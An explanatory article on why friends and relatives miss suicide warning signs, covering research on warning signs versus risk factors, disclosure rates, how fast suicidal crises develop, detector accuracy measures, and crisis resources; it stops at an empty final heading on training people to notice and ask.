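# Missed warning signs of suicide among friends, and what algorithms can detect in messages

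## Warning signs, risk factors and the measures of a good detector

When someone dies by suicide, the people who knew them often look back over the last weeks together and find that several of them had noticed something. One friend remembers a remark about being a burden. Another had sent three messages and got no answer, and a cousin had unexpectedly been given a record collection. Each had an ordinary explanation at the time, and nobody acted. Such cases raise the questions of how much a suicidal person lets others see and whether those others can recognize it before the outcome is known. Friends now hold many of their conversations by text on their phones, so a computer program could in principle read all the messages together. Whether it would notice what people miss is a separate question that is harder to answer than it seems.

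Anyone worried about a particular person can act without settling these questions, by asking directly whether the person is thinking about suicide, staying with them, and contacting a crisis line. Asking does not increase suicidal thoughts, according to the US National Institute of Mental Health's *5 Action Steps to Help Someone Having Thoughts of Suicide*. *What to do when someone is at risk*, from the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, advises a worried friend to "assume you are the only one who will reach out". People in the United States can call or text 988. For people elsewhere, the International Association for Suicide Prevention's *If you’re in crisis, help is available right now* links to a directory of verified helplines in over 150 countries.

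### Who is at risk, and when

A risk factor is a lasting trait or circumstance that raises the chance of suicide over years. *Risk and Protective Factors for Suicide*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists a previous attempt, depression and other mental illnesses, chronic pain, job or money problems, bullying, and the suicide of a relative, along with conditions that affect a whole community, such as poor access to health care. Many people live with several of these for decades.

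A warning sign is a change in what a person says or does that may point to danger within hours, days or weeks. In *Suicide Prevention in Youth*, King, Harness and colleagues (2025) contrast warning signs with risk factors, explaining that research on risk factors had identified which young people were at greatest risk but had not helped parents or teachers know when to worry.

The current official list in the United States is short. NIMH's *Warning Signs of Suicide*, revised in 2025, groups the signs roughly as follows:

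- **Talk** of wanting to die, of great guilt or shame, or of being a burden to others.
- **Feelings** of being empty, hopeless or trapped, of unbearable emotional or physical pain, or of extreme sadness, anxiety, agitation or rage.
- **Changed behaviour**, such as making a plan, withdrawing from friends, saying goodbye, giving away important things, making a will, taking dangerous risks, swinging between moods, eating or sleeping more or less, or using alcohol or drugs more often.

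Any of these signs is a reason to get help soon, particularly, NIMH adds, if the behaviour is new or has recently increased. Without that condition, lists of warning signs and risk factors overlap. Hopelessness, isolation and substance use are also among the CDC's risk factors. *Warning Signs of Suicide*, from the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), even includes chronic illness among its signs for adults, although an illness that has lasted ten years is not evidence that anything has changed this week. Long-term heavy drinking is a risk factor, but it is a warning sign if a man who hardly drank until his divorce in March now drinks every night, a change that only someone who knew him before then can see.

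Rudd, Berman and colleagues (2006) gave an influential early version of the distinction between warning signs and risk factors in *Warning signs for suicide*. They presented a set of signs that a working group of the American Association of Suicidology had chosen by consensus. Expert consensus is a reasonable start, but it can't show that the signs come before deaths. If they do indicate immediate danger, their link with death should be strongest in the few weeks after they appear and then fade, while a risk factor should matter at least as much over a year as over a month.

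Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues (2025), in *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration*, examined 269,374 evaluations from the health system for US veterans. Clinicians had recorded warning signs and risk factors on a standard form, and the study tracked deaths by suicide over the following 30 days and the following year. When a clinician had recorded direct preparations for suicide, the suicide rate was 4.5 times the rate after other evaluations over 30 days, and 2.85 times over a year. For talk of suicide, the ratio fell from 2.5 to 1.95. When a clinician had recorded a prior attempt, the rate was not detectably different over 30 days (a ratio of 0.88, with a margin of error from about 0.5 to 1.5), but it was 42% higher over the year.

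That is roughly what the theory predicts, though the ratios come from simple comparisons that don't adjust for age, diagnosis or the other items on the form. After adjustment, direct preparations were still associated with about double the 30-day rate. Only 144 of the evaluations preceded a death within 30 days, so the margins of error are wide. The patients had also already reached a clinician's suicide evaluation, and 86% of the evaluations were of men, so this group is very different from the people a friend would be observing.

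The vaguer signs looked more like risk factors. The ratio for hopelessness was about 1.6 at both a month and a year, while increased isolation and substance misuse showed a clear link only over the year. A past stay in a psychiatric hospital, which the form listed as a risk factor, was associated with nearly twice the death rate even in the first month. On this evidence, the term "warning sign" fits talk and acts aimed at suicide much better than it fits general distress, though distress is still a good reason to ask someone how they are.

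Comparing a person with their own recent past gets closer to what a friend can do. King and colleagues describe a study of 105 adolescents who had attempted suicide, in which the adolescents and their parents described the 24 hours before the attempt and also an earlier 24 hours. A family history or an old diagnosis is the same on both days and so cannot explain a difference between them. Three changes stood out in the accounts of adolescents and parents alike: communicating about suicide, withdrawing from people or activities, and trouble with sleep. (Everyone interviewed knew which of the two days had ended in an attempt, which may have coloured what they remembered.)

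Devon County Council, an English local authority, also says in *It's safe to talk about suicide* that "There may not be any" warning signs, and that a person in crisis may be joking, going to work and talking about future plans. Such behaviour is a countersign, which reassures observers and so offsets a worrying sign they might otherwise have taken seriously. The council advises asking anyway.

### Thoughts, attempts and deaths

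Claims about "predicting suicide" can refer to suicidal ideation, suicide attempts or suicide deaths. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish to be dead to an active plan. NIMH defines a suicide attempt as self-harm that is intended to end one's life but does not result in death. In a suicide, the person dies from such self-harm. A detector that finds one of these well may not find the others well, partly because some are much more common than others.

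For the United States the official numbers on thoughts and attempts come from a yearly household survey of more than 60,000 people. SAMHSA (2026) gives these results for 2025:

| In the past year | Adults (18 and over) | Adolescents (12 to 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Had serious thoughts of suicide | 13.9 million (5.3%) | 2.6 million (10.3%) |
| Made a suicide plan | 4.9 million (1.8%) | 1.3 million (5.1%) |
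| Attempted suicide | 2.3 million (0.9%) | 738,000 (2.9%) |

The survey depends on what people are willing to report, and it excludes anyone living in an institution. It also asks about *serious* thoughts, so it may miss a passing wish not to wake up.

Suicide counts come from death certificates. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 48,824 suicides in 2024 and a provisional 48,789 in 2025. *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025 Following a Two-Year Decline* (2026), from the US health policy research organisation KFF, instead puts the 2025 count nearly 250 above that of 2024. By either source, the total was about 49,000 in each year. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* gives a 2024 rate of 13.7 per 100,000 people, adjusted for the population's mix of ages.

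About 5,300 in every 100,000 adults have serious thoughts of suicide, and about 900 attempt it. For each person who died by suicide in 2025, about 340 adults and adolescents reported serious thoughts of suicide and about 60 reported an attempt. Worldwide, more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, about one death in every hundred, according to the World Health Organization's *Suicide data*. *Suicide data* also suggests, more tentatively, that more than 20 people attempt suicide for each adult who dies by it.

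People who report suicidal thoughts differ as a group from people who die by suicide. Adolescents report serious thoughts of suicide at about twice the adult rate. Yet CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* reports that the death rate in 2024 was highest among people aged 80 and over, and nearly four times as high for males as for females. A program trained to recognise suicidal thoughts in teenagers' messages would therefore be based on a group quite unlike the old men who die by suicide at the highest rate.

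Whether poor sleep appears to predict suicide depends on the comparison and the outcome. Trouble with sleep was one of the three changes in the day before an adolescent's attempt. But among the veterans whom Saulnier and colleagues followed, sleep disturbance had almost no relation to death within 30 days (a ratio of 1.05). Both results can be true because the first is about attempts and compares the day before with an earlier day for the same teenager, while the second is about deaths and compares patients with other patients, about a quarter of whom slept badly anyway.

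### Measuring a detector

A friend who notices a warning sign and a program that scores a message are both detectors, and the same few measures apply to both. A smoke alarm is a simpler example. Suppose an alarm hangs in a badly wired restaurant kitchen for 1,000 evenings and a fire breaks out on 100 of them (these numbers are invented).

| | Fire | No fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm sounds** | 90 | 90 |
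| **Alarm stays silent** | 10 | 810 |

The base rate is how common the event is, regardless of whether the alarm sounds. Fires occurred on 100 of the 1,000 evenings, so the base rate is 10%. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true cases that the detector flags. The alarm sounded for 90 of the 100 fires, so its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the detector does not flag. The alarm stayed silent on 810 of the 900 evenings without a fire, so its specificity is also 90%.

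A cook who hears the alarm wants to know how likely it is that there is a fire. This probability is the positive predictive value, or precision, which is the share of alarms that are true. The alarm sounded 180 times and 90 of those were fires, so its precision is 50%. Although the alarm is "90% accurate" in both of the earlier senses, half of its alarms are false because evenings without a fire outnumber evenings with one by nine to one. For a rarer event, the share of true alarms would be even lower.

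How much a low share of correct alarms matters depends on what people do when an alarm sounds. Ninety false alarms would be ruinous if each one emptied the restaurant, but nobody would mind them if the cook only had to glance at the stove. A friend who asks about suicide and is wrong has had an awkward conversation, so a friend doesn't need to be close to certain before asking.

Most detectors also have an adjustable threshold. If a smoke alarm is set to go off at a lower level of smoke, it will catch more fires but also react to more burnt toast, so its sensitivity rises and its specificity falls. Researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), which summarizes performance across all thresholds. For a smoke alarm, the AUC is the chance that the smoke reading is higher on a randomly chosen evening with a fire than on a randomly chosen evening without one. A value of 0.5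 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC is useful for comparing two detectors, but it doesn't show how many alarms will be false in a particular kitchen.

The veterans' data show the same trade-off. Clinicians had marked suicidal ideation in 128 of the 144 evaluations that preceded a death within 30 days, a sensitivity of 89%. They had also marked it in two-thirds of all the others, so its specificity was only 33%. (Specificity would be far higher among the general public, because many of these patients were evaluated after a screening question had already turned up suicidal thoughts.) Direct preparations, the sign on the list most strongly linked to death, had a specificity of 96% but a sensitivity of only 16%.

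A study that looks only at people who died by suicide can't show how common warning signs are among everyone else. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Age-specific profiles of suicide warning signs among Korean suicide decedents, 2013–2020*, found at least one warning sign in the police records of 92.9% of 96,501 people who had died by suicide in South Korea. The signs included depressed mood, anxiety and complaints of physical discomfort, and investigators coded them partly from what relatives, acquaintances and coworkers said after the death. Because these people already knew the outcome, 92.9% can't be read as the share of cases in which a watchful family would have noticed a sign beforehand. Nobody put the same questions to the families of Koreans who were anxious or in pain in those years and did not die.

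## What suicidal people tell others and what they keep hidden

Relatives interviewed after a suicide can report only what they knew. To learn how much suicidal people reveal to others, researchers can instead ask living people who have had suicidal thoughts. The easiest thing to count is disclosure, which means telling another person, in speech or writing, about one's suicidal thoughts or acts.

Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues (2023), in *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours*, combined 94 studies with about 1.04 million participants and estimated that 45.9% of suicidal people had told someone about their suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The confidence interval, which shows how precisely the studies estimate that average, is 41.9% to 49.9%. The prediction interval, where the result of another such study would probably fall, is much wider, at 12.3% to 81.8%. Only one in eight suicidal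 people might have told anyone in one group, and four in five in another, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group and even less reliable for a particular friend.

When the researchers removed outlying studies, the average barely changed and the prediction interval narrowed to between 35.8% and 55.7%. But that left only 33 of the 94 studies, and removing the most extreme two-thirds of the results is bound to make the rest look more alike.

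### Why the rates differ so much

Part of the spread comes from the time frame. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* (Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people in five US states and found that 75.6% of the 1,074 who had ever had suicidal thoughts had told someone. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* (Mérelle, Foppen and colleagues, 2018) looked at 719 Dutch adults who had seriously thought about ending their lives in the past 12 months and found that 48% had not discussed it with anyone. People have more chances to tell someone over a lifetime, and a person who told someone decades ago but nobody since still counts as having disclosed.

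Hallford puts the rate for thoughts in the past month lower again, at about 38%, in *Most people thinking about suicide don’t tell anyone*, an article about the meta-analysis. This figure best matches the situation of a friend who is worried now.

The questions differed too. The Americans saw a list of eleven kinds of confidant, from an intimate partner to a suicide hotline, and marked the ones they had "told". The Dutch were asked whether they had "discussed" their thoughts with others, and answered yes or no. A list helps people remember whom they told, and people more readily count a single blurted sentence as telling someone than as a discussion.

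Disclosure rates may also depend on who is in the sample. More than half of the Dutch group had had suicidal thoughts only "a few times" in the year, and those with more frequent thoughts were more likely to have talked about them. *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample* (Brausch, Kalgren and Howd, 2024) covers 100 adolescents in a US crisis unit. Of those with a history of suicidal ideation, 75% had told someone, 16% had told nobody and the rest skipped the question. Some may have been in the unit because they had told someone. But Rodriguez and colleagues cite another clinical sample in which only 8% had disclosed.

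Disclosure was less common among people who had died by suicide than in community samples. Hallford found no documented disclosure for close to 60% of those who had died. This is surprising because, among the living, people with more frequent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt are more likely to have told someone. Part of the difference may come from how studies count disclosures. Living people report their own, but a dead person's disclosure is counted only if whoever heard it remembered it and someone recorded it. A person who told only a friend whom investigators never contacted is recorded as having told nobody. Telling someone may also sometimes lead to help, so that some people who disclose survive.

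Hallford and colleagues also found higher rates of disclosure when it was written online than when it was reported verbally. People may type things they can't say aloud, which would matter for any program that reads messages. But they may also admit more on a web page than to an interviewer, and what they post to strangers may differ from what they text to a friend.

### Whom they tell, and whether it helps

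Rodriguez and colleagues asked the 812 Americans who had disclosed to name their confidants and rate each one from 1 (extremely harmful) to 5 (extremely helpful). People could name several, so the shares overlap.

| Confidant | Share of disclosers who named them | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate partner | 40.0% | 3.83 |
| Friend | 34.1% | 3.78 |
| Parent | 21.1% | 3.52 |
| Other relative | 18.1% | 3.67 |
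| Psychiatrist | 17.6% | 3.99 |
| Psychologist | 16.3% | 4.31 |
| Doctor or general practitioner | 10.3% | 3.88 |
| Suicide prevention hotline | 5.5% | 3.73 |

The 34.1% who told a friend is a share of those who told anyone. Of everyone in the survey who had ever had suicidal thoughts, 277 out of 1,074, or about a quarter, told a friend. The true share may be a little higher, because the counts for individual confidants don't account for all 812 people who told someone. The share who told any particular friend would be smaller. The survey dates from spring 2022, before general-purpose chatbots became an easy alternative to telling a person.

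Every average rating of confidants in Rodriguez and colleagues' table is closer to 4, which meant "somewhat helpful", than to 3. Their description of most confidants as "neither helpful nor harmful" on average therefore seems too gloomy. Professionals scored higher than personal contacts overall, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance among the 210 people who had told and rated both. Parents had the lowest average and the most varied ratings, so some conversations with them went well and others badly.

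Adolescents may be more likely to confide in friends than in parents. In the studies that Brausch and colleagues review, between 69% and 80% of adolescents who had disclosed self-harm or suicidal thoughts had told a peer, and far fewer had told a parent. In their own crisis-unit sample, about 54% of those who had disclosed suicidal thoughts had told a peer and about 26% had told a parent. But they also cite a scoping review in which parents were the main confidants for suicidal thoughts.

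People who tell others about their suicidal thoughts may not get a response. Heesen, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *The forever decision*, interviewed 27 Dutch adults who had survived a suicide attempt in the previous year. When asked what could have helped prevent the attempt, most said that others had not taken their suicidal thoughts seriously enough. Of the 27, 25 had been receiving psychological care at the time.

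### What parents know, and what friends know

What a person thinks they have disclosed can differ from what the other person understood. Researchers have to ask both people to measure the difference, as they have done with adolescents and their parents.

*Parent-adolescent Agreement About Adolescents' Suicidal Thoughts* (Jones, Boyd and colleagues, 2019) drew on clinical interviews with 5,137 adolescents aged 11 to 17 and, for each of them, an adult who was nearly always a parent. When adolescents reported ever having thought of killing themselves, half of the parents were unaware of it. When they reported recurrent thoughts of death, which are vaguer, three-quarters of the parents were unaware. Conversely, when parents reported that an adolescent had thought of killing themselves, 48% of the adolescents denied it.

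Measured against the adolescents' own answers, these parents' reports had a sensitivity of about 50% and a precision of about 52%. But the adolescents' answers aren't always accurate. A fifteen-year-old girl may have forgotten something she told her mother two years ago, or may not want to repeat it to an interviewer. Or her mother may have misunderstood a remark. Since nobody can tell from the answers alone which of these happened, Jones and colleagues recommend asking more than one person.

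Caregivers can miss most cases of suicidal thinking even when their answers usually match the young person's. In *Discordance Between Thoughts of Death and Suicidal Ideation Among Latinx Youth*, O'Reilly, Dellucci and colleagues (2026) asked 120 pairs of young people and caregivers in a Midwestern US city about the past two weeks. The pairs gave matching answers about thoughts of suicide 89% of the time, but in nearly all of those matches both people said no. Sixteen young people said they had thought about killing themselves, and ten of their caregivers said the young person had not. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.43, close to the 0.47 that Jones and colleagues had found. In the earlier studies that O'Reilly and colleagues review, between 37% and 75% of young people who reported thoughts of death or suicide had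 a parent who said there were none.

Rodriguez and Brausch and their colleagues asked people whether they had told a friend, but didn't ask the friends what they had understood. These studies therefore don't show what share of cases friends recognize, which Jones and colleagues did measure for parents. A teenager's best friend may well know more than the parents do. An adult's friends, who may see the person once a month, have fewer chances to notice signs than a parent in the same house, and the parents in the Jones study missed half of the cases.

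### Reasons for silence

Hallford lists shame, fear of rejection, worry about burdening others and a belief that nothing can be done as reasons people hide suicidal thoughts. Some people fear being sent to hospital or given treatment they don't want, especially if an earlier disclosure went badly. Others doubt they can find the words, or cope by not thinking about the subject. In the studies that Brausch and colleagues review, adolescents also worried that a counsellor would tell their parents and that people would accuse them of seeking attention. Some expected the thoughts to go away without help.

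Several of these reasons make people most likely to stay silent with those who would want to know. Someone who feels like a burden has a reason to spare their closest friends. In the Dutch survey, people with fewer social contacts were more likely to have told nobody, but emotional loneliness, the lack of a close attachment, made no detectable difference. Mérelle and colleagues suggest that having someone available may matter more than how close the relationship is. In the survey by Rodriguez and colleagues, married Americans were, if anything, less likely to have told anyone than those who had never married. Black and Hispanic respondents were less likely to have told anyone than white respondents, which the researchers connect with stigma and barriers to mental health care.

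People hide things from professionals too. *Can clinician's risk assessments distinguish those who disclose suicidal ideation* examined standard risk interviews in England's public talking-therapy programme and found that a third of participants had concealed a past suicide attempt.

The wording of a question can make it easier to hide suicidal thoughts. As Hallford points out, "How are you doing?" invites the answer "Yeah, not bad," which a person can give without lying. Hallford suggests asking a plain question, such as "Are you having thoughts of ending your life?", and telling the person that they don't have to answer right now, so they can talk about it later.

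### How quickly things change

Even an honest answer about suicidal thoughts can be out of date within hours. *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) followed 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. Five times a day for six weeks, they used a phone app to rate how much they wanted to kill themselves and how strongly they intended to, from 0 to 10. During some hours they repeated the ratings every ten minutes. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. Intent changed faster than desire. A person's current intent helped predict their intent for the next two or three hours, while current desire helped predict later desire for about 20 hours.

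The results depended on how often the researchers asked. Using only the widely spaced surveys, they estimated that a spell of severe suicidal desire lasted 9.5 hours. With the ten-minute surveys, the estimate fell to 1.4 hours. Six of the 31 people who ever reported high intent did so only in the ten-minute surveys, so five questions a day would have missed them. Coppersmith and colleagues also report that, although everyone in the study had recently been suicidal, zero was the most common answer about desire for 56% of them and about intent for 74%.

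Because suicidal spells can be short, a friend who asks about suicidal thoughts on Tuesday afternoon may get a truthful no from someone who was in danger on Monday night. That is a reason to ask about the last few days too, and to ask again later. Short spells are also a reason for hope, because a friend who stays for the evening may see the person through the worst of one.

Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues interviewed 82 patients at a hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, within three days of a suicide attempt for *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009). Nearly half (47.6%) said they made the attempt within ten minutes of first thinking of suicide in that episode, and 74.4% said they made it within ten minutes of deciding to. The patients were recalling a very distressing time, and people who survive an attempt may have reasons to play down how long they had planned it.

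Other samples give a wider range, partly because researchers start the clock at different points:

- Counting from the decision, 24% of people who had nearly died in an attempt said it took them less than five minutes, and another 47% said an hour or less, according to *When?*, from Harvard's Means Matter project.
- Among Indian patients, Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, in *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, found a median of 30 minutes for the whole process, and about a quarter took more than two hours.
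- In a group of 2,274 people described in *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time*, about 60% attempted suicide on the day the thoughts developed, but 19% did so more than a week later.

ScienceAlert reported on a study in which most people who had attempted suicide had thought about it for either less than five minutes or more than three hours. A single average may hide this split.

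All of these people came to researchers' attention through an attempt and then looked back on it. *Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior among primary care patients* (Bryan, Allen and colleagues, 2023) instead enrolled 2,744 patients at US military clinics and interviewed them again after six and twelve months. Fifty-two reported an attempt or coming very close to one. Thirty of these (57.7%) said their suicidal thoughts or plans in that period began on the day of the attempt or near-attempt, or later, and nine (17.3%) reported no thoughts or plans beforehand. The numbers are small, and the researchers lost contact with a third of the patients, but the result agrees with the hospital interviews.

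The interviews by Heesen and colleagues seem to contradict this. Their participants first had suicidal thoughts at a median age of 15, and most had considered how they might attempt suicide long before they did, typically about six years earlier. More than half had made some preparation long in advance. Some had written down passwords for relatives to find, or had become reluctant to plan holidays with friends. The group was small, mostly women and mostly in treatment, so long histories were to be expected.

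Still, the two findings can describe the same person. Deisenhammer and colleagues asked when the current episode began, while Heesen and colleagues asked when suicidal thoughts had first appeared. Someone who has thought about suicide on and off since school may still go from feeling calm to attempting suicide within an hour. In the study by Bryan and colleagues, 70% of those whose crisis came on quickly had a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Friends of such a person may have almost no warning on the day of an attempt, even if they have had years to talk about it.

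Many of the Innsbruck patients were in touch with someone even on the day of the attempt. All but two said they could have contacted another person between the first thought and the attempt, and 63 did, mostly by phone and mostly with a partner, relatives or friends. Sixteen of them told that person they wanted to die, and 25 felt they had at least hinted at it. Deisenhammer and colleagues add that such conversations may have prevented attempts by many other people, who would therefore not have entered the study.

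## How friends and relatives read the signs, and what stops them acting

A hint about suicide, like those some of the Innsbruck patients gave on the day of their attempt, helps only if the listener recognises it and acts. To find out what prevents this, *Recognising and responding to suicidal crisis within family and social networks* (Owens, Owen and colleagues, 2011) examined the deaths of 12 men and two women aged 18 to 34 in London, south-west England and south Wales. None of the 14 had been in contact with specialist mental health services in the year before they died, so the people around them may have been the only ones who could have noticed anything.

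The study is a variant of the psychological autopsy, in which researchers reconstruct a dead person's last months from interviews and records. The researchers recruited the next of kin for 14 of the 53 deaths that met the criteria. The next of kin also decided whether the interviewer could approach anyone else. There were 31 interviews, 25 about eight of the deaths and one about each of the other six. The interviewer asked people to tell the story in their own way and then asked more specific questions, rather than working through a list of symptoms.

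Owens and colleagues sort the obstacles into three stages. The suicidal person has to communicate their distress, someone has to recognize it, and then someone has to act. Things went wrong at every stage, often for reasons that make sense in ordinary life.

### Distress that comes out sideways

Some of the dead had always been private people. Informants also described a shared understanding that young men don't talk about their feelings. One sibling had tried to get a brother to talk, usually after a few drinks, but didn't push him, because that might make him uncomfortable. Others thought the person had kept quiet out of shame, or to spare a parent who already had too much to cope with.

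Alcohol made it easier for people to speak, but it also made their families less likely to believe them. One mother got phone calls in the early hours from a son who was too drunk for her to understand. A father heard his daughter threaten to kill herself and thought it was "the drink talking". Owens and colleagues suggest that after enough nights like these, a family may stop listening to anything the person says when drunk.

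Joking had a similar effect. One young man told a friend more than once that he was going to kill himself, but he said it with a smile, as casually as a greeting. Talk of suicide had one of the clearer links with death in the veterans' records, but the friend was not convinced because the young man didn't show the emotion he expected.

### Signs and countersigns

Looking back, nearly all the informants could name warning signs. The person had gone quiet, avoided touch or eye contact, flown into unusual rages or talked about death. But they also remembered many "countersigns", this study's term for signs that the person seemed fine. The person had gone to work as usual, laughed with friends, made plans, and told a worried mother that everything was OK.

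Owens and colleagues suggest that some people may have put on a show of normality to keep others from stepping in, some may have been trying to carry on bravely for their family's sake, and others may not have made up their minds. A person torn between living and dying can plan a holiday and prepare for death in the same week, and be sincere about both. One widow said that in her husband's last few weeks she had seemed to be married to two different men, one of them very calm. If suicidal spells can come and go within hours, as Coppersmith and colleagues found, a sincere plan for next month is weak evidence that someone is safe tonight.

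Knowing someone well can make it harder to see that they are in trouble. A mother who saw her child all the time got used to each small change. Close relatives can also easily find innocent explanations. When one woman couldn't reach her son, she told herself that he had probably gone to Lanzarote again, and another mother took her daughter's irritability for ordinary teenage moodiness. A young man's despair after his wife's traumatic death alarmed nobody because it seemed a natural response.

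People also have an idea of what kind of person dies by suicide. Owens and colleagues call this candidacy, a term from research on popular ideas about who is likely to have heart disease. One father knew his daughter was depressed, but she had always bounced back, so he worried more about his son, who had severe asthma. Even after the death, several informants insisted that the person had not been the suicidal type.

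In other families, love and trust kept people from seeing or acting on the signs. One man's partner repeatedly talked about suicide but promised she would not do it, and he felt that loving her meant taking her word. When another family's son told his mother he was confused about his sexuality, she was so intent on showing she accepted him that she didn't see how much help he needed.

Some people half knew what might happen and protected themselves. One wife pushed the thought of suicide away so that she could stay positive for the children. A friend who had just started a job sensed that something was going to happen, didn't want to be there when it did, and pulled back. Both were trying to keep their own lives going under strain, and it would be unfair to conclude that they didn't care.

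Owens and colleagues borrow the idea of normalcy bias from disaster research to explain this pattern. People with this bias, who have never lived through a catastrophe, tend to disregard ominous signs and act as if nothing were wrong because they badly want everything to be normal. The researchers think the same thing can happen inside a family, where admitting the danger would have painful consequences for everyone. They add that the threshold for alarm may rise each time somebody explains away a worrying incident.

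The comparison seems apt, but the belief that things will turn out all right is usually correct, because most people who frighten their friends do not die by suicide. Experience therefore does little to weaken that belief. A friend who holds it can still ask the person about suicide.

### Knowing and not acting

Several informants had recognised that something was seriously wrong. Some spoke to the person about it, and others deeply regretted that they had not. Young men said they didn't know how to start such a conversation. One group of friends could see that a man was taking dangerous amounts of drugs, but they were heavy users themselves and thought he would call them hypocrites. A colleague left a man alone because everything about his behaviour suggested he wanted to be alone. A father worried about intruding on a son who was trying to become independent.

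Friends and relatives often said nothing because they were afraid of doing damage. One man was terrified that saying the wrong thing would drive his partner to suicide. A sibling was afraid of hearing "stay out of my life".

Telling someone else might have eased the burden, but that could be difficult too. One mother found it very hard to speak to her child's father after a bitter divorce. In another case, an employer knew that a young man had been off sick since February but would not tell his father, who rang in July because his son was answering neither phone nor email. The father knew about his son's silence but not his absence from work, and each sign was easier to dismiss without the other.

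Sometimes the suicidal person had asked for secrecy. One friend thought about speaking to somebody at a man's workplace, but that felt like informing on the man, who might have lost his job. Someone else had promised his partner not to talk to her mother. He kept the promise, partly because he thought breaking it might set off the crisis he feared, and later wished he had broken it. Having a confidant is generally thought to protect people against suicide, but a confidant who is sworn to secrecy has to judge the danger alone. That is a good reason for a friend to avoid promising secrecy, and to say early on that keeping the person safe may mean involving someone else.

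Outside help was hard to find or frightening to call on. Even health care workers complained that they didn't know what was available. One young man dreaded being sectioned (the British term for compulsory detention in a psychiatric hospital), and a friend who knew this did not call the police. One woman had believed that her love and the children's would heal her partner.

More information would have helped the father who kept ringing his son, but it would have done much less for the man who had promised not to tell, because he already knew about the danger. Even with an accurate automated alert, he would still have had to decide whether to break his promise.

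Owens and colleagues say that public campaigns tend to follow a formula they call "see-do": if you see this sign, take that step. A variant, "see-say-do", tells people to encourage the person at risk to take the step. Both assume that the public can learn which signs to look for, and that people who spot one will act rationally and follow the advice. The interviews cast doubt on both assumptions. The researchers would rather training dealt openly with people's fears and reassured them that saving a life may require breaking the usual rules about minding their own business.

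The study by Owens and colleagues is good evidence of what the barriers are like, but not of how common they are or how many deaths would have been avoided without them. Its 31 interviews all took place after the death, when informants already knew the outcome. The researchers had no matching interviews about suicides that somebody prevented, so the study can't show whether friends in those cases faced fewer barriers or overcame the same ones. They also acknowledge that informants may have dwelt on countersigns and barriers to explain, to themselves as much as to others, why they had not been able to stop the suicide. People without close ties are missing, as are the families in the other 39 deaths. To protect informants' identities, the researchers moved some details between cases and printed quotations without case numbers, so a reader can't tell whether five of these barriers affected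 one family or five different ones.

### What young men's friends noticed

Only some of those informants were friends. For *Communication and interpretation of emotional distress within the friendships*, Sweeney, Owens and Malone interviewed 15 Irish men aged 19 to 30 who had each lost a male friend to suicide in the previous five years. Most were students or professionals and all had volunteered, so they don't represent young Irish men in general, but they described many of the same obstacles.

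The friends often discussed their worries with each other, but not with the person they were worried about. One man, whom the researchers call Glen, remembered a night when his friend walked off. Everyone in the group agreed that this wasn't like him, but nobody asked him if he was OK. Another group discussed what to do about a friend whose drinking was getting out of control, but they didn't want to patronise him. Two of the 15 had confronted a friend, one about drunk driving and the other about selling drugs. Low mood seems to have been harder to raise, perhaps because there was no single act to object to.

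These men opened up when they drank. Several had learned something important about their friend only over a few pints, and two said their friend had talked about suicide while drinking, to them or to others. The next day the friend would act tough again, and the others assumed he hadn't meant it or wouldn't remember. Sweeney and colleagues want campaigns to tell young men that a friend may mean what he says when drunk, and suggest putting posters in bar toilets. Following up the next day, when everyone is sober, would also avoid the awkwardness of deciding on the spot whether he means it.

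When a friend disclosed suicidal thoughts, some of the men told him that suicide was stupid. One asked what would happen to his own life if his friend died by suicide. Another, who had already lost one friend, got angry when a second called him for help. People respond this way when they are frightened for someone, but Sweeney and colleagues worry that a friend who is met with anger or disapproval may not confide again. The interviewees had not explored why their friend felt suicidal, and they had not asked anyone for advice.

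Reassurance could stop people from acting on what a friend had disclosed. One interviewee, called Ronan in the study, had considered getting help for his friend. Then the friend told him that he had made preparations to end his life but had undone them because they had talked it through. Ronan took this to mean that the danger had passed. Only he and one other person knew, and at work the next day he forgot about it. The evidence from the veterans suggests that recent preparations are among the most serious warning signs, even if the person has since reversed them, but Ronan, who was about 17, could hardly have known that.

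The men also expected a suicidal person to be isolated, in debt, on drugs or mentally ill, but their friends had been popular and good company. One of these friends had joked for months about giving away his belongings and having karaoke at his funeral. People put this down to a morbid sense of humour. Giving away possessions is on NIMH's list of warning signs, but the list has no guidance on how to interpret the behaviour of someone who only jokes about it.

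The Irish men did not describe the friends they had lost as mentally ill. In *Men's Behavior and Communication in the Days Prior to a Suicide*, a psychological autopsy based on interviews with relatives, 86.7% of the men who died had a diagnosed mental disorder. Most of the relatives recalled symptoms that had appeared or worsened in the last weeks, and many described withdrawal and anger. The men who died may have been different in the two studies. But depression in men can also appear as anger or aggression, which people are less likely to recognise as depression, so some of the Irish friends may have mistaken symptoms for bad temper or a wild night out.

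In other cases there may have been little for anyone to see. *Eight ‘truths’ about suicide* notes that many deaths come without warning and that people who die have frequently hidden their intentions. Like friends, clinicians often see little danger. The paper cites figures from the UK's National Confidential Inquiry on people who had been in touch with mental health services in the year before they died. Of those whose risk was rated at the last contact, clinicians had put 83% at low or no risk.

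### Training people to notice and ask

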